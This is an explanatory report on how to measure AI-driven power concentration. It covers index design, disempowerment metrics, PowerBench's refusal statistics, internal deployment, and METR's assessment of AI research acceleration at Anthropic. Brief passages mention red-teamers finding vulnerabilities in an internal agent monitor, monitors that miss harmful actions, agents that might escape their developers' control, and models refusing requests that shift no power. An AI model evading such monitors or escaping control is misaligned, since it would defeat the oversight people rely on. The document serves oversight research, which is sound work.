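The paper designs an index but reports no scores, and none appear to have been published as of December 2026. It carries out the first of ten steps in a standard OECD handbook on composite indicators, defining the concept. Kim and colleagues provisionally judge that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, based on cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the spread of capable models. These are all bases of power, the kind of evidence that their framework was supposed to go beyond.

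### How the weights can decide the ranking

Suppose an index scores a developer and a regulator from 0 to 10 on two dimensions. The developer gets 8 for bases and 2 for means, and the regulator gets 4 and 5. If w is the weight on bases:

score = w × bases + (1 − w) × means

| Method | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Equal weights, with the top of the scale for bases set twice as high | 3.0 | 3.5 |
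| Geometric mean | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The developer leads only if bases get more than three-sevenths (about 43 percent) of the weight. Carroll and Kenkel could use the outcomes of past disputes to set how much soldiers and steel should count, but there is no comparable record of outcomes for conflicts over AI. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *PSI-Delphi*, argue that structured expert judgment is unavoidable when such a record is missing, and they propose using a panel of synthetic experts to derive the weights. That would be awkward here, because AI companies' products would help determine how much each source of those companies' power counts.

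Other choices, such as how to scale the indicators, matter as much as the weights. In the third row of the table, the developer's resources have not changed, but a higher maximum cuts its score from 8 to 4 and the regulator's from 4 to 2. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025), an index of AI development in the United States and Chinese regions, scales every indicator between preset high and low values, then gives 20 percent of the weight to industry and the economy, 15 percent to technical performance and 10 percent to social impact. Many other weights would look reasonable too.

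The geometric mean in the last row is the square root of the two scores multiplied together. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) rates AI systems with a weighted geometric mean because this kind of average penalizes lopsided scores. An actor with a zero on any dimension scores zero overall. This makes some sense for bases and means, since a resource that nobody can exploit gives no power, but it would make no sense for two resources that can replace each other, such as owned and rented chips.

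An index can at least report whether its results change under different weights. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) scores governments' legal powers over misinformation, with 1 point each for coverage and correction, 2 for removal of content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. Counting every power equally produced the same regional pattern, with the highest averages in Asia-Pacific and Africa and the lowest in the group of Western states. The ranking of individual countries could still change. A country with coverage and imprisonment scores higher than one with coverage, correction and removal under the weights (6 against 4), but lower when every power counts equally (2 against 3).

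A statistically robust score can also measure the wrong thing. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) went through an independent statistical audit, but it records whether governance measures exist and does not directly assess whether they work.

### Would a profile be better than a score?

An index could avoid the need for overall weights by publishing the developer's 8 and 2 beside the regulator's 4 and 5. Kim and colleagues lean toward this approach. They want a profile of each actor, a set of figures for each pair of actors, and a written explanation, although they allow for adding the figures up.

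The strength of a profile is that some conclusions hold however the dimensions are weighted. If the developer's score for means rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, its total must rise too. An actor that leads another on every dimension must also have the higher total, but such leads become rarer as dimensions are added. If six dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two actors would lead on all six about 3 percent of the time. The figure would be higher in practice because rich actors tend to do well on several dimensions.

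A profile still has a weighting problem, because its score for bases combines money, data and computing power, which have no common unit. Readers who want to know who is more powerful will also weight the scores themselves, probably without noticing. Even so, a profile seems the better choice, especially for following one actor over time.

*Who Can Change Course* (2026), a review of how far countries can steer their own use of AI, compares countries on the five components of an OECD index instead of its total. The data are for 2024 and cover 38 countries, including France and the United States but not China. AI has changed a lot since then, and presenting the components separately doesn't make the data more current.

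### Metrics for lost human influence

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned more with whether people in general are losing influence to AI than with which group has the most power. They suggest metrics for the economy, culture and politics, but none is easy to use.

*AI's share of GDP* would be a category separate from labor and capital. National accounts have no such category, and it is unclear how to calculate one. Suppose a lawyer produces $60 of work an hour alone and $100 with an AI model that could produce nothing by itself. Hourly output would fall by $40 without the model and by $100 without the lawyer. Counted this way, their contributions add up to $140, more than the two produce together, so there is no single correct way to divide the output. Even a perfect figure would not distinguish lost influence from willing delegation, because the share would rise in the same way whether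 the lawyer chose to work fewer hours or her firm dismissed her.

*Unsupervised AI spending* is easier to count in principle, because companies and payment firms could label purchases that AI agents make. There seems to be no official statistic on it yet. It is hard to define which purchases are unsupervised. One manager might approve 500 purchases in five minutes without reading them, while another sets a strict budget and lets an agent buy what it needs. Only the second manager's spending would count as unsupervised, though she probably has more control over it.

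*The complexity of legislation* is meant to show whether people can still understand the laws that govern them. Its data are excellent, the best of these three metrics, because parliaments publish their laws and software can measure length, vocabulary and cross-references. But it has perhaps the weakest link to influence. Laws were complicated long before AI, and people with chatbots may now understand long laws better than the previous generation understood short ones. A one-sentence law that ordered an agency to follow a model's recommendations would be very simple, yet it would give up a great deal of human influence.

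Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular culture that people create. They do not settle how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes such proposals mainly for this. If everyone uses AI to write code, they may have lost control of their software or may just be getting more done.

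The post suggests interviewing users and planting mistakes to see whether human overseers notice them. If an official approves 98 of 100 recommendations from an AI system, either the system is very good or the official has stopped checking. Adding 20 plainly wrong recommendations would help show which is true, since an official who catches 18 of them is still in charge, while one who catches only 2 is approving them without real review. A commenter objected that such tests mostly find the failures testers expect, and miss the reasons an institution might ignore a problem its staff had noticed, such as fear of liability. The objection is fair, but planted errors would still be far more informative than a count of AI users.

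### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Interviews also have a weakness, since people may like being steered. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that kept the text private. They call a person disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Deferring to an AI model or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after getting GPS, does not by itself count as disempowerment.

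The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In other cases, users asked the AI to write romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether someone has kept control.

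This study is the most careful attempt so far to separate lost control from willing delegation, but it mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterward. It also looks only at individuals, so its figures would not change if a few companies gained control of the economy while every chatbot user still acted on her own values. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack.

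### Counting the people whose agreement is needed

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, observe that there are no widely accepted metrics for the loss of human agency. They propose metrics that resemble the Banzhaf index and are based on *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member. The metrics would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

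For example, in a committee of three officials that decides by majority, any two can carry a motion, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. If the committee gives votes to two AI systems, a majority becomes three out of five, and there are ten minimal coalitions. Only one is all human, and three consist of one official and both AI systems. A single official can therefore win without the other two, even though officials still hold most of the votes.

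The method works best where there are formal votes. If the AI systems only draft the options, the voting rules produce the same three human coalitions as before, even if the drafts leave out what the officials would have chosen. Moon and Boudreaux include this agenda control among their three routes to lost influence, and in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle. He suggests tracking three warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. A falling override rate could also mean that the system has improved, so it would need a check, such as planting errors to see whether people catch them. Moon and Boudreaux are developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new model affects human decision-making.

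### What PowerBench tests

AI models could shift power without anyone intending it if they help some people gain power and refuse others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) looked for such differences using 576 requests of three types. In *self-empowerment*, the user gains power without taking it from anyone. In *disempowerment*, the user wants someone else to lose power but gains none. In *power grabbing*, the user takes power from someone else. Another 192 requests shifted no power but touched on topics that models often refuse, such as dark fiction.

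They sent the requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Different versions of the requests changed the language, the nationalities of the user and the affected party, or whether the user claimed to be an AI agent. Another AI model classified the nearly 500,000 responses as refusals or not. On a sample of 60, its classifications matched the majority of human judges 88 percent of the time.

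| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | 23.6% |
| No power shifted | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often, although the models' average refusal rates across the three types of request ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 percent. Models refused 13.8 percent of attempts to take power from an individual and 41.3 percent of attempts to take it from a whole society. When the requester was an AI agent rather than a person, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power and rose by about 40 percent for other requests.

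Unexpectedly, models refused less often when asked to help others take power from the United States than when asked to help Americans take power from others, and there was no sign that this depended on the developer's country. The effect was small, with average refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points when the American and Chinese sides swapped roles. Individual models also refused more in some languages than in others, but these differences mostly canceled out across models.

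A refusal rate is a very indirect measure of power in Dahl's sense. Suppose a model refuses to advise one candidate for a promotion 20 percent of the time and a rival 25 percent. If its advice raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points, the difference in refusals changes their prospects by only 0.1 percentage points. A person who is refused can also rephrase the request or ask a model that hardly ever refuses. Martorell and colleagues tested only first replies to invented requests that involved no harmful or illegal means, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. They say that they measured bias in refusals, not its effect on how power flows.

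Small effects could still add up across hundreds of millions of users. To estimate the total, researchers would need to know how many people make such requests, which models they use, and how often the advice works. Martorell and colleagues tried weighting the models by their traffic on OpenRouter, but a single model accounted for 40 percent of the result. PowerBench looks more useful for detecting changes between models. If a popular new model favored one country's users much more than its predecessor did, repeating the test would probably reveal it.

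### How much concentration is extreme?

Competition authorities use a numerical threshold to identify highly concentrated markets. No such threshold exists for power, and researchers who warn of "extreme concentration" of power do not all mean the same thing by that phrase.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions for such concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must severely disempower a majority of people, and their position must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs give no figures, but they describe the harm as global, which implies that more than four billion people would have to be disempowered. A government that used AI to control a billion people permanently would therefore not meet the definition, though most people would readily call that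 extreme.

In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, humanity as a whole can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen without a ruler, and perhaps without anyone having planned it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, so dependence on AI alone does not qualify. Moon and Boudreaux offer the most exact threshold, an end state in which a single minimal coalition, which could in principle be one human dictator, decides everything.

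*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, uses a much looser definition. Its "power centralization" category covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality.

| Definition | Who ends up with power | Who loses it | Must it be lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
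| Stead and Hobbs | One actor or a small group | Most people | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly nobody in particular | Humanity | Yes |
| Moon and Boudreaux | One minimal coalition | Everyone outside it | Yes |
| Saeri and colleagues | Certain entities or groups | Not specified | No |

A company that captured 5 percent of the world's income, but that a court could still break up, might fit only the last definition. An economy that AI systems ran for no human's benefit would fit Kulveit and colleagues' definition, but probably not Stead and Hobbs's. Probabilities based on different definitions therefore can't be compared.

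The requirement that a loss be lasting creates another problem, because it calls for a prediction. Nobody can confirm that an arrangement is irreversible until attempts to reverse it have failed, and by then a warning would be useless. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess in advance whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital could do this by switching off its scheduling software for a day, but an equivalent test for a country is much harder to imagine.

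### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues also used the Delphi method, but their experts supplied the numbers, whereas Kim and colleagues want experts to choose what to count. Between September and November 2025, the panel rated 24 risks from AI in three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years.

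Power centralization received an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest risks at 3.49. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 18.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 12.1 to 24.8) if governments and organizations took no new measures, and at 11 percent if they took practical and affordable ones. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

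These figures describe what experts believe about the future, not how concentrated power is now. The confidence interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, so it would be just as narrow if all the experts shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues caution that the results summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

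The 18 percent figure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of catastrophe. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or led to something like a worldwide collapse of democracy. One expert might see a 15 percent chance of the financial loss and a 3 percent chance of the collapse, and treat the two as mutually exclusive. Another might see no chance of the loss and an 18 percent chance of the collapse. Both would answer 18 percent, even though the second expert considers a collapse of democracy six times as likely as the first does.

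The survey is still useful for deciding which risks deserve attention, and the experts' written reasons suggest things others could check, such as whether the companies that build AI also capture most of its benefits. But if the estimated risk were 25 percent in a repeat of the survey, that could be because power had become more concentrated or because the experts had read more about the risk.

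## Who is in a position to measure

Anyone can test an AI model that is on sale, and a patient outsider can estimate how many chips its developer has. Very few people know what the developer's unreleased models can do or how the company uses them. Most of those people work for the developer, and a contract or a law usually limits what the others may publish. Nearly all of them also have a stake in the results of any measurement.

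| Measurer | What they can see | What they may publish | What they gain from the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Unreleased models, research records, customers' use | Almost anything they choose | Investment if they look fast, lighter regulation if they look slow |
| Cloud and chip companies | Orders, deliveries, electricity use, how busy the chips are | Totals for investors, but rarely customers' details | Sales, if demand looks strong |
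| Governments and intelligence agencies | Whatever they can compel, buy or intercept | Little about secret sources or military uses | Budgets, or an advantage over rivals |
| Independent evaluators | What developers agree to show them | What the access agreement allows | Reputation, donations and future access |
| Academics, statisticians and journalists | Public records, surveys, leaks, released models | Nearly everything except private details | Attention for a striking result |

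A developer can have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much its research has sped up. Before it sells shares, it may want investors to believe that its research is speeding up. If a rule applies to companies whose research has doubled in speed, it may prefer to report a figure just under double. A cloud company is often the first outsider to learn that a developer is expanding, but it may not know what the developer is using the chips to compute, and it would lose customers if it disclosed information about them.

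People without special access have the most freedom to publish. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the institute's work. None met the institute's standard for an employee. Outsiders can repeat such a test on a model that is for sale, but not on one that a company uses only internally.

### How internal deployment hides a gain

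In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organization that develops it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems this way first, and some may never be released.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, and an unreleased model makes each of them 50 percent more productive. The company now does the research of 1,500 people with the same payroll and chips. If it also moves a fifth of its chips from serving customers to running the model, its revenue will probably fall. An outsider who tracked its headcount, chips and sales would conclude that the company was standing still or shrinking.

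GDP would not show the gain either. Statisticians count software and research that a company produces for itself as investment, but they value it mostly by its production cost. If the company spends the same amount on wages and computing as before, they record the same investment, even though the company produces 50% more research.

Stix and colleagues argue that such gains could compound. AI researchers are the scarcest workers in the industry, so a company that automates some of their work can build a better model, which automates more of it. The leading companies would then pull further ahead, and might offer less to outside customers to keep their advantage. They warn that this could lead to an "undetected" accumulation of power that disrupts democratic institutions.

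This is a scenario, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the companies know little about internal deployment. The argument also has a gap, because research capacity is only a base of power. To get anyone else to do something, the company has to sell a product, fund a campaign, break into a network or make a threat. Some of these actions leave evidence, but it may come late. If a company releases each model six months after its staff start using it, and progress then doubles in speed, the public falls as far behind as it would have with a twelve-month delay at the old speed.

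The proposed remedy is to share critical information with selected company staff and government agencies before a system goes into internal use. In return, companies might receive better access to energy or help with security. Officials would be better informed, but the public would still have to rely on their account of what they had learned.

### Anthropic's three measurements

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Five days later the company published three measurements that it thinks would help the public follow that pace, with a snapshot of its own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* defines them as follows:

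- *AI-led research*: how far AI, as opposed to people, is building the next version of itself.
- *Oversight of agents*: how well the company can oversee, and intervene in, what AI agents do on its systems.
- *Compute allocation*: how the company divides its computing power among different uses.

According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), Anthropic chose its metrics because it worries about a shift from AI that "collaborates" with people to AI that "leads", for example by deciding which research to pursue. Agents also delegate work to dozens of other agents, which makes them harder to supervise. The company included computing power because it is the main input to AI research and among the easiest to verify.

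AI's share of research depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours of programming and 20 hours of choosing experiments. AI now does all the programming in one hour, and people still choose the experiments. AI does 83 percent of the work if each task is weighted by the hours it used to take people. It accounts for 5 percent of the hours now worked and makes none of the decisions about which experiments to run. A company could honestly publish any of these figures. The share of decisions is the best guide to whether people still control the research, but it is the hardest to count because a researcher may simply accept the experiment that a model suggests.

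Earlier figures from Anthropic have the same problem. The company said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its products and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. An engineer who merges eight times as much code is not necessarily eight times as useful, because AI makes it easy to write long programs. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited these figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

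Oversight has a similar gap between coverage and quality. A company that monitors every action its agents take can report 100 percent coverage, even if the monitor misses half of the harmful ones. Someone has to try to get past the monitor to find out what it misses. METR's *Updates* describes a test of this kind at OpenAI. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

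Compute allocation is probably the most useful of the three for studying power, because it shows how far a company is giving up current sales to build better models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the purpose, user, chip type and hours of every job that runs on its chips. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the totals. In their hypothetical example, a company that is racing ahead spends 66 percent of its computing on improving capabilities, and one that has slowed down spends 20 percent. For a developer with a million chips, that is a difference of 460,000 chips, which nobody could detect by counting chips because the total is the same in both cases.

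The weak point is the label on each job, because a company under pressure to slow down could label capabilities research as safety work or as service to a customer. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic log would not withstand deliberate cheating, but think that further checks could limit the error to about 6 percent.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic promised to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. METR had already begun, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. Between August 12 and October 29, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR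 but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR therefore depended on tests that Anthropic had run, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

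The main estimate compares two growth rates on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before October 2025

METR found an acceleration of 1.9, meaning that the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. METR could date an unreleased model by the day when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. An outsider with only public release dates would have left such models out. They mattered to the result because the newest ones made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

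The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies among the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. In the example above, if the index had been rising by 13.6 points a year before October 2025, the same 19 points afterward would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4.

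Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) note METR's caution that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

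In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees reported a far larger effect, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the chips to run it, and the experiment may fail. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

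### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the most important factor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is the wrong thing to rule out. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more. He uses a model in which software progress depends on both:

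progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI. If labor and research compute both double, progress also doubles, with labor contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of the increase. If AI caused four-fifths of the growth in labor and people the rest, AI would account for 44 percent of the increase in progress. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

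The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought extra chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. But Tadepalli's distinction matters for power, because cloud companies and governments can slow a developer down by withholding chips to the extent that its progress depends on research compute, while rivals cannot rent the advantage it gets from an unreleased model.

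### A public report and a private one

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what Anthropic knew. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August said that AI had significantly sped up research but had not doubled its speed. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the speed-up.

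Anthropic had disclosed some of its doubts. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company had lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for its models. Still, a reader of the public version would have placed the company more clearly below two than its own staff did.

The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at that rate, if automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers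 it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company had already passed it. The investor filing was more direct than the August risk report. The time between the two documents may explain some of the difference, but the law also gives companies a strong reason to be frank with investors, who can sue if a filing leaves out an important risk, whereas readers of a voluntary safety report usually cannot.

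### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

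Readers can see METR's conclusion that no clear bottleneck was holding back Anthropic's progress, but not the details behind it. Whether the company's lead will keep growing depends largely on whether there is such a bottleneck.

Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. This argument is serious because, at recent rates of improvement, methods one year ahead of a rival's are worth as much as having six times as many chips. A detailed account of what worked could therefore be more valuable than a new data center. Publishing it might also intensify the race that Amodei wants to slow.

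The argument for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for results. A method for training a model more cheaply would help any competitor that read it. If Anthropic said only that efficiency had improved by a certain factor, competitors would learn what is possible, but not how to do it. Secrets also lose their value sooner when progress is fast, so Anthropic could publish more of the evidence after a year or so without helping competitors much. This would be too late to help decide whether to slow down now, but it would still let others check whether METR's judgment had been sound.

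Until then, how much the report should change a reader's estimate depends on how much the reader trusts METR. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that progress has doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 90 percent of the time if it had. If METR would also report a doubling 20 percent of the time when progress had not doubled, its report should raise the reader's estimate from 50 to 82 percent. If the reader suspects that this false-positive rate is 50 percent, the estimate should rise only to 64 percent.

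METR has a good claim to independence. It takes no payment for its assessments, and donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so no single company can cut off its funding. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But it cannot do this kind of research without companies' permission, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions.

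A company can also influence an assessment by narrowing it. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety midway through an assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. This split was one of the quantities Anthropic had just recommended every developer measure, and the one it had described as easy to verify.

An earlier METR project went more smoothly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control, and mentions no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. Companies probably find it easier to be open about this risk than about how quickly they are improving their models, which is more valuable to competitors and more relevant to power.

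### Official surveys and developers' logs

Secrecy is less of a problem for measuring how widely AI has spread, because thousands of businesses can report their own use. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. About a quarter do, according to figures Fortune reported in December 2026. The sample represents firms of every size and industry, including those that use no AI or use several companies' models.

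However, the bureau counts a firm where one clerk asks a chatbot to tidy up letters the same as a firm that could not operate without AI. The reported share of firms using AI also depends heavily on how the question defines use. The bureau used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, then broadened the question in late 2025 to any business function. The share jumped, mostly because firms that used AI for tasks such as marketing could now answer yes.

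Developers' logs record how people use AI in much more detail than any survey of busy managers could. Anthropic publishes studies of how people use Claude, including its Economic Index, and plans a monthly survey on how people see AI affecting their work. One of its studies analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Software that protects users' privacy classified the sessions, so researchers could see what kinds of work people delegated.

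Anthropic's logs cover only its own customers. If a bank moves its programmers from a competitor's tool to Claude Code, the logs show more use of AI, even though the bank uses the same amount as before. The study also has fewer than two sessions per person over seven months, while the average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, so it evidently covers only a small sample of their use. Session counts are also a poor measure of influence. Ten people who each ask for help with a spreadsheet produce ten sessions, while an engineer who lets an agent rebuild a payment system may produce one.

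| | Official business survey | Developer's usage logs |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Firms of all kinds, including non-users | One developer's users |
| Counts | Firms that say they use AI | Sessions, tasks or tokens |
| Misses | How much each firm relies on AI | Competitors' products and non-users |
| Who controls access | A statistical agency, under confidentiality law | The developer |

Outside researchers can apply to work with confidential Census data in secure facilities. An AI developer decides who can see its logs and which results to publish. It has an interest in findings that make its product look useful and harmless. Anthropic has also published unflattering findings, however, such as its study of users who may have lost control of their own judgments.

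Neither source measures dependence. The survey could do so by asking how long a firm could keep operating without its main AI supplier. The logs contain better evidence, because the developer can see which customers return immediately after an outage and which never come back. Two developers that pooled these records could also see how many customers had switched from one to the other. This information would be among the most useful for judging an AI company's power, but developers have little reason to publish it.

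### What companies have to disclose

Most AI developers disclose little voluntarily. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they make public about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this exaggerates how much more secretive the industry became, because the researchers revised the questions and added new companies, including xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies were least open about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release, and researchers need the information on compute and use to study power.

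Several laws now require some disclosure from the largest developers:

| Law | What developers must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new frontier models | The public |
| | Serious incidents within 15 days, and summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | State emergency officials |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | The public |
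| | Serious incidents within 72 hours | State officials |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The public and state officials |
| European Union, AI Act | Summary of training data | The public |
| | Technical documentation, including training compute, and serious incidents for the most capable models | Regulators |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

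These are safety laws, and most shifts in power would go unreported under them. If a developer used an unreleased model to double the speed of its research, without an accident or buying more chips, it would have no incident to report in any of these places. An auditor in Illinois might notice the change, but would probably be there to check whether the company was following its own safety rules. The reports also would not show that a hospital system had become unable to operate without one company's model, unless something went wrong.

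California's summaries of internal risks come closest. In them, developers must tell officials something about models they have not released, and a company would find it hard to assess those models' risks without considering how much AI speeds up its research. But the summaries need to cover only catastrophic risks, and the public has no right to see them. The training compute figures in the EU's documentation would also be useful to researchers, but they too go to regulators, not to the public.

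The laws may also reach fewer models than their drafters intended, more because of their thresholds than their wording. Most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the thresholds in California and New York, so the duties that apply to each frontier model may not cover them. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. In most of them, the word "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release, and a few mentioned internal use explicitly.

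Ordinary financial law may turn out to be more revealing. Investors want to know many of the same things as people who study power, and they have had much longer to get disclosure requirements written into law. Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States have to disclose when a single customer accounts for at least a tenth of their revenue. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, now has to follow such rules. Such a disclosure would show how much the company depends on one large buyer, though not how much the buyer depends on Anthropic.

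### What governments keep to themselves

Governments can compel companies to answer questions. Under the voluntary framework of June 2026, the US government can also examine leading models before their release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about this framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

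Officials can reasonably withhold test questions, and perhaps some results, because a description of how they test a model for hacking ability could help a hacker, or help a developer prepare its model for the test. This doesn't justify keeping the rules secret, such as which models qualify, how long officials may take and what a company can do if it disagrees. Officials who can delay a product by weeks have considerable power over its developer, and in this case they also control the evidence of how they use that power.

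Official secrecy also covers governments' own use of AI. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that neither a foreign ministry nor its AI supplier has much reason to disclose their contract. The ministry does not want rivals to know which negotiations it uses AI to prepare for, and the supplier does not want to publicize failures or break a confidentiality agreement. They screened almost 80,000 research records and found only 12 papers on the subject. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how many ministries rely on the same few models, or how hard it would be for them to switch suppliers.

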